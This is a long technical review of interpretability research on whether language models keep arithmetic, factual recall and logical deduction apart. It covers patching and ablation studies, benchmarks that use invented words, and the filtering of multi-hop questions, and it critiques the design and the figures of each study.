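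The puzzle doesn't remove differences in difficulty either. Mistral-7B got 96% of questions about the plain rule right and 70% of those about the "or" rule, so changing C to E also makes the question easier. The accuracies of the three models aren't directly comparable. Gemma-2-9B solved about 83% of "or" problems, and both models did worse on "and" problems. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on a mixture of the two was 86% in the main results but is described in an appendix as nearly perfect.

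The researchers also describe the models as "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until the question arrives. The main experiment can't establish this, because the two prompts are identical up to the queried letter. The activations before that letter are the same in both runs, so patching them would change nothing, however much work the model had done there. *A Implies B* acknowledges that lower layers may already have substantially processed the rules and facts.

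### Longer deductions

In the five-variable puzzle, the proof has only one real choice. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses letters in longer problems, where the model applies one rule after another and writes each step in a code-like notation. At every step it lists the facts proven so far, selects one or two, names a rule and adds the conclusion to the list. The task is hard for 8B models; Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1 8B about 50%.

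Nguyen and colleagues checked where four models were uncertain, which they defined as giving a token a probability below 0.8. Most uncertain tokens were at three choices: which proven fact to use, whether to add a second one, and which rule to apply. They then wrote pairs of prompts for each choice. In one example, Q is true and the rule is "If Q then P". If the fact Q is replaced with K, the model should write K instead of Q.

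Each pair allows two kinds of patch. Restoring the activations at the altered fact or rule identifies heads that read it, and restoring them just before the choice identifies heads that help make it. The heads that read the fact or rule were mostly in earlier layers. For the choice of rule, restoring a single head in Llama raised the probability of the right token by more than 30 percentage points.

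Some of these choices involve more than logic. When several facts and rules are usable, any of them gives a valid next step, and the model has to follow the solved examples in the prompt to choose the expected one. The examples use breadth-first search, which uses up the facts already available before following the consequences of new ones. A model that selects a different fact may be reasoning correctly but failing to imitate the examples. Another kind of pair, in which the examples follow a different search order, partly separates correct reasoning from imitation, but the basic measure of accuracy depends on both.

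In the more important test, ablation, Nguyen and colleagues switched off the top-ranked heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on the letter problems fell to nearly zero in every model, while switching off 3% of heads at random lowered it much less. Accuracy also fell on problems with other content. Phi-4 dropped to 44.6% on PrOntoQA, where guessing would give 50%, and to 29.2% on ProofWriter, where guessing would give about 33%. The models still wrote their reasoning in the right format, so they hadn't simply stopped following the instructions.

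This shows that the heads matter beyond the letter puzzles, but all three tests use the same code-like notation. The result is less favourable on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper's introduction calls the drop in performance slight, but in the detailed results, removing all the heads did substantially more harm than removing random heads. Removing the heads for any one choice did about as much harm as removing random ones. The researchers suggest that broad knowledge tasks also use deductive heads. Alternatively, many of the heads may not be specific to deduction. Three in Llama read facts, rules and rule conditions alike, and a head that finds a relevant phrase in a list of rules could be just as useful in a multiple-choice question.

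A fairer comparison task would require the same reading but no deduction. In the five-variable puzzle, the question could be "what is the truth value of A?", which the model can answer by repeating a fact from the prompt. Heads that mattered equally for this question and the question about C would be heads that find information in a text. Neither study runs such a test, so the case that the heads are specific to logic is incomplete.

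### Moving the facts into the prompt

Invented categories, like letters, can keep stored facts out of a problem. PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He introduced in 2023, takes this approach. A prompt might state that every wumpus is a tumpus and that Max is a wumpus, then ask whether Max is a tumpus. The sentences resemble ordinary English more than "A implies B" does, but the model can't use facts about real animals to answer.

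Invented words also let researchers predict exactly what an intervention should do. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, give a model a list of facts in the form "The r of X is Y" and ask it to follow a chain of two to six of them. Suppose the list includes the facts that the dask of Grunkum is Velto, the prin of Velto is Mabrek, and the prin of Osket is Tullen. The prin of the dask of Grunkum is then Mabrek. If the researchers replace the activations where the model has written "Velto" with those for "Osket", the answer should change to Tullen.

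Patches that only damage the model would rarely produce that particular word. In Qwen3-4B, patching a written step at layer 8 of 36 gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. Editing the visible word gave it in 88.2%. The paper tests whether models use the reasoning they write down, and concludes that editing the text overstates how much they do. Its design is useful for separating abilities because it uses Grunkum and Velto instead of familiar facts, so the model can't already know the answer or reject the altered step as false.

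But this task contains very little logic. The model finds a sentence, takes a name from it and looks for the next sentence that mentions that name. In a further experiment, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the fact in the original list instead of the written step, and the answer changed as predicted in 83% of cases. So the model still had to retrieve facts, but it took them from the prompt, whereas for an ordinary question it would take them from its weights.

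This retrieval wasn't easy either. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B produced a usable run for 120 of the 250 problems, compared with 224 for Qwen3-4B. Even in the smaller model's usable runs, patching a step gave the predicted answer in 68% of cases with two steps and only 30% with six. Both models come from one family and the larger has only 4 billion parameters, so current large models might find the search trivial, though they would still have to do it.

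The same applies to the five-variable puzzle. Of the 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B's circuit, four locate a rule, three move information and four attend to facts. Most of what *A Implies B* calls a reasoning circuit therefore finds and moves text. Some searching is unavoidable when a problem's premises are in the prompt, so "logic" in this literature often includes the search. A comparison with factual recall may therefore partly measure whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

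### Putting the rules in the prompt

Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, apply the idea to a whole benchmark. It has 125 rules, with ten questions for each, in five categories: operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual stories. Each prompt states a new or altered rule, such as the definition of an unfamiliar mathematical symbol, and the model has to apply it. The researchers call these tasks "knowledge-orthogonal" and give a definition of the term. Write P(R) for the degree of belief in the right answer from the rule alone, and P(R, K) for the belief from the rule and background knowledge together. The influence of knowledge is then

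β = (P(R, K) − P(R)) / P(R)

If the rule alone gives a probability of 0.8 and adding knowledge lowers it to 0.6, β is −0.25. A task qualifies only if β is at most slightly above zero, which excludes tasks where knowledge helps much. But the definition lets β fall almost to −1, so it allows tasks where knowledge gets in the way. This fits badly with another condition, that the two probabilities should be nearly equal. In practice, nobody can measure a trained model's P(R), the probability with the rule alone, because the knowledge is in the same weights that allow the model to read the rule.

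The counterfactual stories give an indirect measure. Their questions have one answer that is right in the story and another that would be right in real life. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original tests, answered 92.8% correctly and gave the real-life answer in 5.2% of cases, which is 72% of its errors. For GPT-4o the share is 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so random guessing would produce the real-life answer in about a third of errors. The higher shares look like stored knowledge overriding the stated rule. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the pattern shows that writing a rule in the prompt doesn't remove the influence of what the model has learned.

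Ma and colleagues based the stories on 25 works of anime, television, film and games, and a model's training data may describe the rules of some of these works. The model could then get the right answer from memory rather than from the rules in the prompt.

The remaining categories show how hard it is to remove every other ability at once. The operation tasks define new symbols, but applying them can require calculus, matrices or ordinary arithmetic, which the model must already know how to do. Calculation was also a frequent source of error in the cipher tasks. The rules can also be long, averaging about 4,600 characters for the counterfactual stories, compared with 51 for the operations. A low score on the stories could therefore come from poor reading of a long text. This may not matter much for comparing whole models, but it matters more for patching, because KOR-Bench has the same variety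 of wording and length that *A Implies B* set out to avoid.

### Shortcuts with invented words

An invented word prevents a model from remembering the answer, but the model may still find it without the intended reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that every blim is a fep and that several blims purr. The best general conclusion might be that all blims purr or that all feps purr, depending on what the prompt says about other feps. A model that always chooses the broader category would be right whenever the answer is feps and wrong whenever it is blims. It would score 50% on an even mixture of the two, which might look like moderate ability.

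Such a model would be especially misleading in a patching study limited to problems the model solves, because those would all have the broader answer. The circuit would reproduce the right answers and so pass a sufficiency test, even though it contained no inductive reasoning. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would expose the problem, because the two accuracies would add up to about 100%.

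The five-variable puzzle is designed to block one shortcut. In the test questions, D is always true. If D were false, A might be the only true letter, and a model could choose it without reading the rules. With both A and D true, the model has to work out which rule the question is about. This blocks only the shortcut the researchers thought of, but shortcuts are easier to anticipate in a fixed template than in a benchmark of varied questions.

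### Training a model on an invented language

All these methods have to work around what a model already knows. Training a new model lets researchers choose which facts enter its weights. *LoLaMeMe* (Desai, Guo and Sengamedu, 2024) does this with an artificial programming language. A typical program is "a = 2; b = 1; c = (a/b) + X; e = c * Y; print(e)". The program defines the lowercase variables, but X and Y are global variables. Their values stay the same throughout the training data and do not appear in the test programs. If X is 3 and Y is 4, the model must recall both numbers to reach the answer, 20.

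This is the only one of these designs that both includes recall from the weights and controls it. The researchers know every planted fact and can set how often the model sees it. However, they don't remove calculation. Their "logic" is a chain of arithmetic operations, so their test of "logic and memory" is a test of calculation and recall. They also compare the accuracy of different types of model without intervening on the models' components, so their work is more a starting point for interpretability than an interpretability result.

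The accuracies are strange enough that they should be treated with caution. GPT-2, a small transformer that the researchers trained from scratch, solved under 1% of the programs with global variables. Hyena, which uses a different mechanism in place of attention, solved 14%, and the best combination of the two solved 36%. When the programs stated every value, so that the models had nothing to recall, all of them scored below 1%. Supplying the facts made the task harder, although the spider question would lead one to expect the opposite.

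Desai and colleagues suggest that the models mainly memorised the global variables and learned little about the operators and local variables. The training programs had always included global variables, so programs without them were also unfamiliar. But a model that hasn't learned the operators shouldn't be able to score 36% by calculating, so some of those answers may come from a shortcut. After training on 40 million programs without global variables, Hyena scored 67% on such programs and GPT-2 scored 19%. The low scores therefore came from the training data rather than from an inability to do the task.

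Arithmetic is harder to remove than knowledge, because a problem about quantities needs numbers. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*, Ye and colleagues (2024) limit the arithmetic instead. They train models on iGSM, a set of computer-generated school maths problems in which all arithmetic is modulo 23. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 17 × 8 gives 21 rather than 136. No result is larger than 22, and each operation has only 529 possible pairs of inputs, few enough for a model to memorise. Errors should then mostly reflect a failure to work out which quantities depend on which.

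Modular arithmetic limits the difficulty of the calculation without removing it, and changing an early quantity still changes the later results. It also helps only if the model has trained on this arithmetic. The calculation would be harder for an ordinary pretrained model, which would have to find a remainder after every step.

### Whether small models solve the task in the same way

A model trained on one task is easier to control, but it may not solve the task as a general model does. *A Implies B* tests this by training small transformers only on its logic puzzle. The smallest to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three attention heads each and no MLPs. It didn't have the four separate families of heads.

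The second layer produces a signal at the queried letter that indicates which type of rule the question is about. For a plain chain of rules, the activations at that position also encode the answer, and a simple classifier could read it from them more than 97% of the time. The third layer only has to pass it on. The same kind of classifier was right about 27% of the time for a rule with "and" or "or". For these rules, the first two layers encode part of the answer and the third completes it.

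The researchers confirmed the signal's role by intervening on it. When they subtracted it from problems about the plain chain, the model consistently gave the right first letter for the other chain. Adding it to problems about the "and" or "or" chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the queried letter, as expected, but more than 90% of the time the model didn't give the first letter of the plain chain. The signal controls where the third layer attends, but the rest of the answer depends on work that the second layer has already done for only one type of rule.

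*A Implies B* interprets this as a difference between models trained on one task and models with general training. The small model mixes its steps together and prepares answers early, while the large ones use separate heads in sequence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model worked on longer chains of rules and had no MLPs. It also had only three layers, so it couldn't have passed information through four families of heads in succession, as Gemma does. A deeper model trained on the same data might work more like Gemma.

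Even so, the small model got every problem right without the four families, so a model doesn't need them to solve the puzzle. A researcher who finds an efficient method in a small, purpose-trained model can't assume that a pretrained model uses it. Removing the other abilities therefore helps most with pretrained models, where the researcher can't control which abilities the model already has.

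## The case for keeping the mixed task and changing one factor

A problem that needs only one ability is easier to study, but it can't show how a model combines several. In the spider question, recalling that a spider has eight legs helps only if the 8 reaches whatever does the multiplication. Some researchers therefore keep the whole problem and change one factor. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the numbers or only in the operation, ask for different parts of the solution to the same problem, or select questions after checking that the model knows the facts involved.

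### Three kinds of arithmetic pair

Stolfo and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with pairs of plain questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" These barely count as mixed tasks, since the model only has to recognise the operation and calculate, but the pairs separate factors that normally change together.

| What changes | Example | A component with a large effect may carry |
|---|---|---|
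| Operands and result | Sum of 25 and 7 (32); sum of 11 and 17 (28) | The operands or the result |
| Operands only | Sum of 25 and 7 (32); sum of 14 and 18 (32) | The operands |
| Operation and result | Sum of 11 and 7 (18); product of 11 and 7 (77) | The operation or the result |

The researchers generated 50 pairs for each of the four basic operations and six wordings, using numbers up to 300, each of which is a single token for GPT-J. They patched the whole attention output or the whole MLP output of one layer at a time.

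At the last position, attention had its largest effects in layers 11 to 18, with a peak at layer 13 for both kinds of operand pair. When the result stayed the same, the MLP effects dropped and their peak moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The researchers conclude that attention brings the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 add information about the result.

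To put a number on the change, they define the relative importance of the late MLPs, meaning those in the second half of the layers at the last position:

relative importance = (sum of log(1 + effect) over late MLPs) / (sum of log(1 + effect) over all MLPs)

When the result stayed the same, this share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% in GPT-J, from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B.

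Another check uses pairs of prompts with the same right answer, where a patch from one can correct the model's mistake on the other. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were the most likely to correct a mistake, while patches at layers 14 to 17 were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. One would expect this if the earlier layers still hold operands, since a patch there could mix the numbers from two different sums.

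The pairs that change the operation are less informative. The late MLPs had a relative importance of 31.4% on these pairs, but the pairs also change the result, and there is no matching set that keeps the result the same. A pair such as 25 + 7 and 4 × 8 would keep the result at 32 but would also change the operands.

Matching the result also works less well for longer problems. Stolfo and colleagues tested Pythia on questions with three numbers, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others. It got 0.9% right, and the late MLPs' share was 13.5%. After fine-tuning, it got 39.7% right and the share rose to 24.7%, which suggests that these MLPs matter more once the model can do the calculation. But when the result stayed the same, the share was still 13.6%, over half of its full value. For the same model on two numbers, it was only 13% of its full value. This is probably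 because two longer questions can have the same answer but different intermediate results. For example, 20 − 8/4 and 21 − 9/3 both equal 18, but the ratios are 2 and 3. In a mixed task, a researcher would need to match every intermediate result except the one under study.

### Comparing arithmetic with copying and recall

The researchers also calculated this share for their two comparison tasks. In the copying task, the prompt states how many Paul has of each of two items and asks about one of them. The other task asks factual questions, including ones about capitals and birthplaces.

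| Task | GPT-J's accuracy | Relative importance of late MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two numbers | 67.8% | 40.2% |
| Copying a number | 86.7% | 8.7% |
| Factual questions | 65.0% | 4.2% |

GPT-J was about as accurate on the facts as on the arithmetic, so overall difficulty probably doesn't explain why the late MLPs' share of the total effect was 40.2% for arithmetic and 4.2% for facts. But a share can also fall because effects elsewhere are larger. For the factual questions, early MLPs at the subject of the question had the largest effects, so the late MLPs could matter for facts and still account for little of the total.

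The researchers also patched each of the 4,096 numbers in layer 19's MLP output separately and picked the 400 with the largest effects on each task. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of these. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, which is what two random selections would share. This overlap is better evidence of a difference than the relative importance because it doesn't depend on effects in other layers, although it ignores how large each effect is.

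Arithmetic and copying had 22% to 23% in common, more than twice the chance level, so some of what layer 19 does in arithmetic probably concerns numbers in general. None of these questions needs both a calculation and a recalled fact, so they can't show what happens when one ability supplies the input to another.

### Asking for part of the solution

Cheng and colleagues use realistic word problems and change what the model has to produce. The problems come from GSM8K, where each takes two to eight steps, and SVAMP, where each takes one step and sometimes includes an irrelevant number. Each problem appears in four forms, shown here with one of the paper's examples.

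| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Arithmetic computation | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Numerical abstraction | The original question, but the model has to give the expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Symbolic abstraction | Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |

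If a model gets the original wrong, it may have set up the wrong calculation or made a mistake in the right one. The other forms help show which happened. But to write y/60, the model also has to know that an hour has 60 minutes. The arithmetic form supplies this fact and the abstraction forms don't, so in this example the design separates calculation from a mixture of logic and recall.

The researchers compared accuracy on GSM8K with and without chain of thought. The table shows the gain from chain of thought in percentage points.

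| Form | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
| Arithmetic computation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Numerical abstraction | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Symbolic abstraction | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Chain of thought helped far more with arithmetic than with abstraction, and the models' smaller room for improvement at abstraction doesn't fully explain the difference. On the symbolic form, chain of thought raised Llama's accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, removing about a fifth of its errors. On the arithmetic form, Llama gained 64.8 points, so its accuracy without chain of thought was at most 35.2%, and chain of thought removed at least 64.8% of its errors. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 61.5% to 74.7% on the symbolic form, and its gain on the arithmetic form implies an accuracy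 of at most 39.5% without chain of thought. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models that fail these problems without chain of thought often do so because of arithmetic rather than poor reasoning.

On GSM8K, however, "arithmetic" means evaluating an expression with several operations and giving only the final number. On SVAMP, where each expression has one operation, even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well at arithmetic, often better than at abstraction. So part of what looks like weak arithmetic on GSM8K is difficulty doing several operations at once.

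The answer format may also favour abstraction. An expression such as x × (y/60) takes several tokens, so even without chain of thought the model can work in stages, using what it has already written to choose the next token. It can't do this when it has to produce a number immediately. A fairer test might ask the model to choose between four expressions by letter, which would take one token.

The scores for symbolic abstraction look fairly reliable in other respects. Llama's accuracy fell only to 42.8% when the researchers reversed the order of the letters, and to 41.0% with random letters. GPT-4o-mini graded the expressions, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of 120 samples. In both disagreements that the paper prints, it marked a wrong expression as correct, so the true scores may be slightly lower.

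### The order of the steps

A model might do well on the separate forms without using the same steps to answer the original question. To check this, Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,600 short word problems with one or two operations and studied the activations at the last position.

They first used logit attribution, which multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally produces the final scores. The result shows which tokens that part of the model already favours. They then patched activations within pairs of problems that differed only in the operation or only in the numbers. In Llama-3 8B, both methods pointed to this sequence for problems with one operation:

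1. In layers 13 and 14, attention brings the operation to the last position.
2. In layers 15 and 16, attention brings the numbers.
3. From layer 18, the MLPs calculate the answer.

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B go through the stages in the same order. In the 7B model, the operation appears in layers 18 to 20 and calculation starts at around layers 22 to 23. In the 14B model, the operation appears in layers 29 to 32 and calculation starts at around layer 36. The sequence resembles the one in GPT-J, where attention moves the operands before late MLPs add the result.

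The best evidence comes from patching between problems that differ in both the operation and the numbers. Suppose the model is solving a problem that requires 11 − 7, and the researcher overwrites its vector at one layer with the vector from a problem that requires 5 + 3. The model should answer 18 (11 + 7) if the copied vector contains the operation but not yet the numbers, and 8 if it already contains the numbers or the result.

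This is roughly what happened. The probability of 18 started to rise with patches at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15. The probability of 8 kept rising and was close to 1 by layer 18. Neither problem has 18 as its answer, so a patch that only damaged the model, or one that copied over a finished answer, would be unlikely to raise the probability of 18.

The researchers then copied the vector from a problem whose answer is x − y into a problem that requires 5 + 3. The probability of 2 rose from layer 13 onwards and overtook that of 8. Since the symbolic problem contains no numbers, the patch can't have brought over 5, 3 or 2. The patch worked about as well when the two problems had unrelated stories, and copying vectors from multiplication or division problems also changed the answer to match the copied operation.

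This result also supports using simplified tasks. The symbolic problem removes the calculation, yet the model represents the operation in a form it can use in the full problem. At least for this step, studying only the symbolic version wouldn't have misled a researcher.

### Pairs that change the answer

Both kinds of pair in the original patching experiment change the final answer. Replacing 5 + 3 with 5 − 3 changes it from 8 to 2, and replacing it with 11 + 7 changes it to 18. A component that carries only the answer would therefore respond to both. The experiments with mixed operations and numbers largely rule out this explanation for layers 13 and 14, because they produce an answer that neither problem has.

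Patching layer 18 produces the answer to the problem the patch came from, but so would patching any layer after the model has worked out the answer. The evidence that layer 18 does the calculation is that patching its MLP alone has the largest effect of any MLP. Cheng and colleagues could have tested this further with pairs like 5 + 3 and 2 + 6, which have different numbers but the same operation and answer. If the layer 18 MLP produces the result, patching it should have less effect on these pairs, as patching the late MLPs did in GPT-J. To test the role of the operation, they could have used 5 + 3 and 11 − 3, which differ in the operation and one number but have the same answer.

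The problems are also much simpler than the GSM8K problems that motivated the study, which have up to eight steps. With one operation, the model can often choose between addition and subtraction from a single word such as "buys" or "eats", which takes little reasoning. Llama got only 16.5% of the two-operation problems right, so the researchers examined only the Qwen models on those. The evidence for the sequence inside the model therefore comes from shorter problems than those behind the finding that arithmetic is the main obstacle.

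The paper swaps the labels on one of the three addition and subtraction pairs it prints. It labels as addition a problem that asks how much space remains on a storage device after somebody saves photos to it. The mistake may be only in the table. If the data contains similar errors, they would weaken the patching results for the operation rather than create them.

### Selecting questions by what the model knows

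These short example problems require no outside facts, so they leave out knowledge retrieval. In tasks that include it, it is hard to change a recalled fact without changing the steps that depend on it. Item filtering avoids this problem by leaving the question unchanged. The researcher asks the model about each fact separately and keeps the question only if every answer is correct. If the model then fails to combine the facts, the reason can't simply be that it never learned one of them.

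Most of this work uses questions that require two facts and no arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Each fact is called a hop, and Stevie Wonder is the bridge between them. The paper tests whether the model recalls the bridge without writing it down.

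To test the first hop, the researchers checked whether the model internally recalled Stevie Wonder more strongly when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described somebody else. To test the second, they checked whether stronger recall of him helped the model use stored facts about him. For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both hops. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first hop, and only the first-hop evidence increased with model size.

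A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" because the tower is in Paris, without retrieving the bridge, France. A good filter therefore also has to remove questions with shortcuts like this.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the birth year of the director of "Jaws". To block shortcuts, they removed any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain, or in which an entity appears in the name of an earlier one. To test recall from memory, they kept only chains in which the model correctly answered the question about each individual fact. They also wrote a version that puts the facts in the prompt, gives every entity an invented name and adds sixteen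 irrelevant chains as decoys.

With reasoning switched off and two facts to combine, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron all got 100% right when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall them. With four or more facts, none scored above 12% from memory. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the models had learned every fact. The decoys can't explain it either, since they should have made the prompt version harder.

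Accuracy on six-fact chains was 36% to 71% when the facts were in the prompt under their real names, 4% to 29% when they were in the prompt under invented names, and 2% to 6% when the models had to recall them. With real names, the models may have combined the prompt with what they recalled. But real names also bring back associations that the invented names were meant to exclude, such as the one between a director's name and a likely nationality.

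### Filtering before patching

Filtering can also select questions for patching. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. In one chain, the film "The Lion King" leads to its main character, Simba (the bridge), and then to Scar (the answer). Yavuz kept a chain if the model answered both single-hop questions and the combined question correctly, and if its score for the answer exceeded its score for the bridge by at least 1. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly, but only 10 or 11 chains per model met all the conditions.

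Yavuz then paired the combined question with the first-hop question, whose answer is Simba. For each chain, he selected 12 neurons in the MLP layers and copied their activations at the last position from the first-hop question into the combined one. The model's answer then began with the bridge, such as Simba instead of Scar, in 9 of 11 chains for two of the models and 8 of 10 for the third. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never made the bridge the preferred answer.

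Patching the selected neurons with activations from the combined question of an unrelated chain also removed 85% to 92% of the preference for the right answer in a typical chain. Much of the effect is therefore damage to the answer that doesn't require the right bridge. But patching from the matching question also raised the bridge's score, so the neurons probably carry some specific information about the bridge as well.

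Another experiment by Yavuz shows an advantage of swapping activations between paired questions over switching neurons off. In a small model that answered questions about capitals, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from a different capital question had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they carried something the task always needs and showed no sign of carrying anything about a particular capital.

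The filter in this study doesn't exclude shortcuts. One chain that passed it for Qwen3-1.7B goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, which a model can answer from the tower's location. In another, the bridge is "Jobs" and the answer is "Steve", so both come from the same name.

The strictness of the filter can also affect the conclusion. In 17 of the 28 chains, across three models, where patching all 12 neurons worked, Yavuz found two groups of those neurons with no neuron in common that could each make the model prefer the bridge. If he had required the answer to lead by 4 instead of 1, only 13 of the 28 chains would remain, and 4 of them would have such alternatives. The proportion would drop from 61% to 31%, making the neurons look less interchangeable. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

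### Questions that survive the filter

The remaining questions are also easier than the full set, especially for long chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, whose questions require two to four facts. The table includes only questions for which the model could recall every required fact.

| Facts required | GPT-J: all facts known | GPT-J: also solved | Llama 3 8B: all facts known | Llama 3 8B: also solved |
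|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531 | 233 (44%) | 1,029 | 609 (59%) |
| 3 | 499 | 133 (27%) | 807 | 330 (41%) |
| 4 | 220 | 42 (19%) | 672 | 275 (41%) |

Studies of how a model combines facts usually look only at the questions it solves. For GPT-J, that leaves 42 four-fact questions. In another 460, it answered wrongly and didn't know at least one of the facts. The counts omit questions that a model solved despite not knowing one of the facts. These were worth reporting because they are the most likely to involve shortcuts.

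Liu and colleagues looked for the bridges and answers inside the models by copying an internal vector into a separate prompt and letting the model generate text from it. They counted a name as decodable from the vector's layer if it appeared in this text. For two-fact questions, Llama's bridge was decodable from about layer 5 at the subject of the question, and the answer from about layer 10 at the last position. This is consistent with the model recalling one fact after the other. For four-fact questions, the order reversed, with the final answer decodable from about layer 4 and the first bridge from about layer 6.

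The researchers suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and later selects among them. The filter suggests another explanation, because it checks that the model knows each fact but not that the answer is hard to guess. Long chains are difficult, so the ones a model solves may disproportionately have answers it can guess from the question. In those cases, one would expect to find the answer before the bridges. Text generated from early layers is also noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, but the reversal for four-fact questions in Llama persisted when they filtered out suspect text.

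A filter based on a model's answers can't show whether the model's training data already combined the facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a friend and an enemy, so a two-hop question might ask for the birthday of somebody's friend. The training data stated everyone's facts separately, and for some people it also included text that combined two facts.

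Models trained only on separate facts recalled 97% of them but answered about 1% of the two-hop questions. When the training data also included text that combined facts, in the best of nine formats, two-hop accuracy rose to 76% for people who appeared in that text. For everyone else it stayed at 1%, even though the model recalled 82% of the single facts about them. A researcher who kept only the solved questions would exclude almost everyone in the second group. The sample would look like evidence that the model can combine facts, even though nearly all its correct answers were about people whose facts the training data had already combined.

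A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it for the second hop of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. All the facts appeared separately in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, but failed if that fact had only appeared alone, even though it could state the fact when asked directly.

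This happens because of where the model looks facts up. When it answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can't retrieve a fact they have never had to look up before. The researchers tested this by training the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions.

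This weakens the main argument for filtering. A researcher who sees that a model knows both facts and still gives the wrong answer might conclude that it recalls well and reasons badly. But this transformer failed at recall, at a point in the computation that a direct question doesn't test. The model is tiny and learned only artificial facts, so large models may not fail the same way. If they do, filtering alone couldn't detect the problem.

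One alternative is to teach an existing model new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts, so the models couldn't have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This success is better evidence that a model can combine facts than a right answer to a filtered question about the real world. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught the models to state the second fact without making it available in the layers where it was needed.

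## The case that the three abilities are not separate inside the model

Filtering and matched pairs both rely on the assumption that calculation, recall and logic are different processes inside a model, but the three may only be categories of tasks. If a model gets from 3×8 to 24 by looking up a stored product, much as it gets from "spider" to eight legs, then calculation and recall work in the same way. A single category could also cover several processes, for example if a model recalls common facts by one route and rare facts by another. Designing a task that requires only one of the three abilities solves neither problem. A researcher could remove every fact and inference from the spider question, leaving only 3×8 + 2×6, and still find components that store associations rather than components that calculate.

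One way to test this is to divide a model's weights by a property that has nothing to do with tasks, then see which tasks depend on each part. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) do this with loss curvature in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

### Shared and specialised directions

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Small changes to the weights of a trained model usually raise the loss, and some combinations of changes, called directions, raise it much more than others. Near a minimum, moving a small distance d in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cd². A flat direction has a curvature close to zero, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

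Earlier research linked high curvature to memorisation, because a small change in the wrong direction can make a model lose a passage it has memorised. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one direction disturbs a piece of grammar that all 1,000 passages in a sample rely on, with a curvature of 2 for each, so the average is also 2. Another direction disturbs only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. The second direction is 20 times flatter on average, even though the memorised passage is far more sensitive to it. Each memorised passage has its own sensitive direction, so their curvatures don't add up, while directions that many texts share stay curved.

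Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so the researchers use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they record the vectors that go in and the gradients at the output, which indicate how the loss would respond if the output changed. They do this for about 20 million tokens and find the main patterns in each set. Pairing one input pattern with one output pattern gives a component of the matrix, with an estimated curvature of

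curvature = (strength of the input pattern) × (strength of the output pattern)

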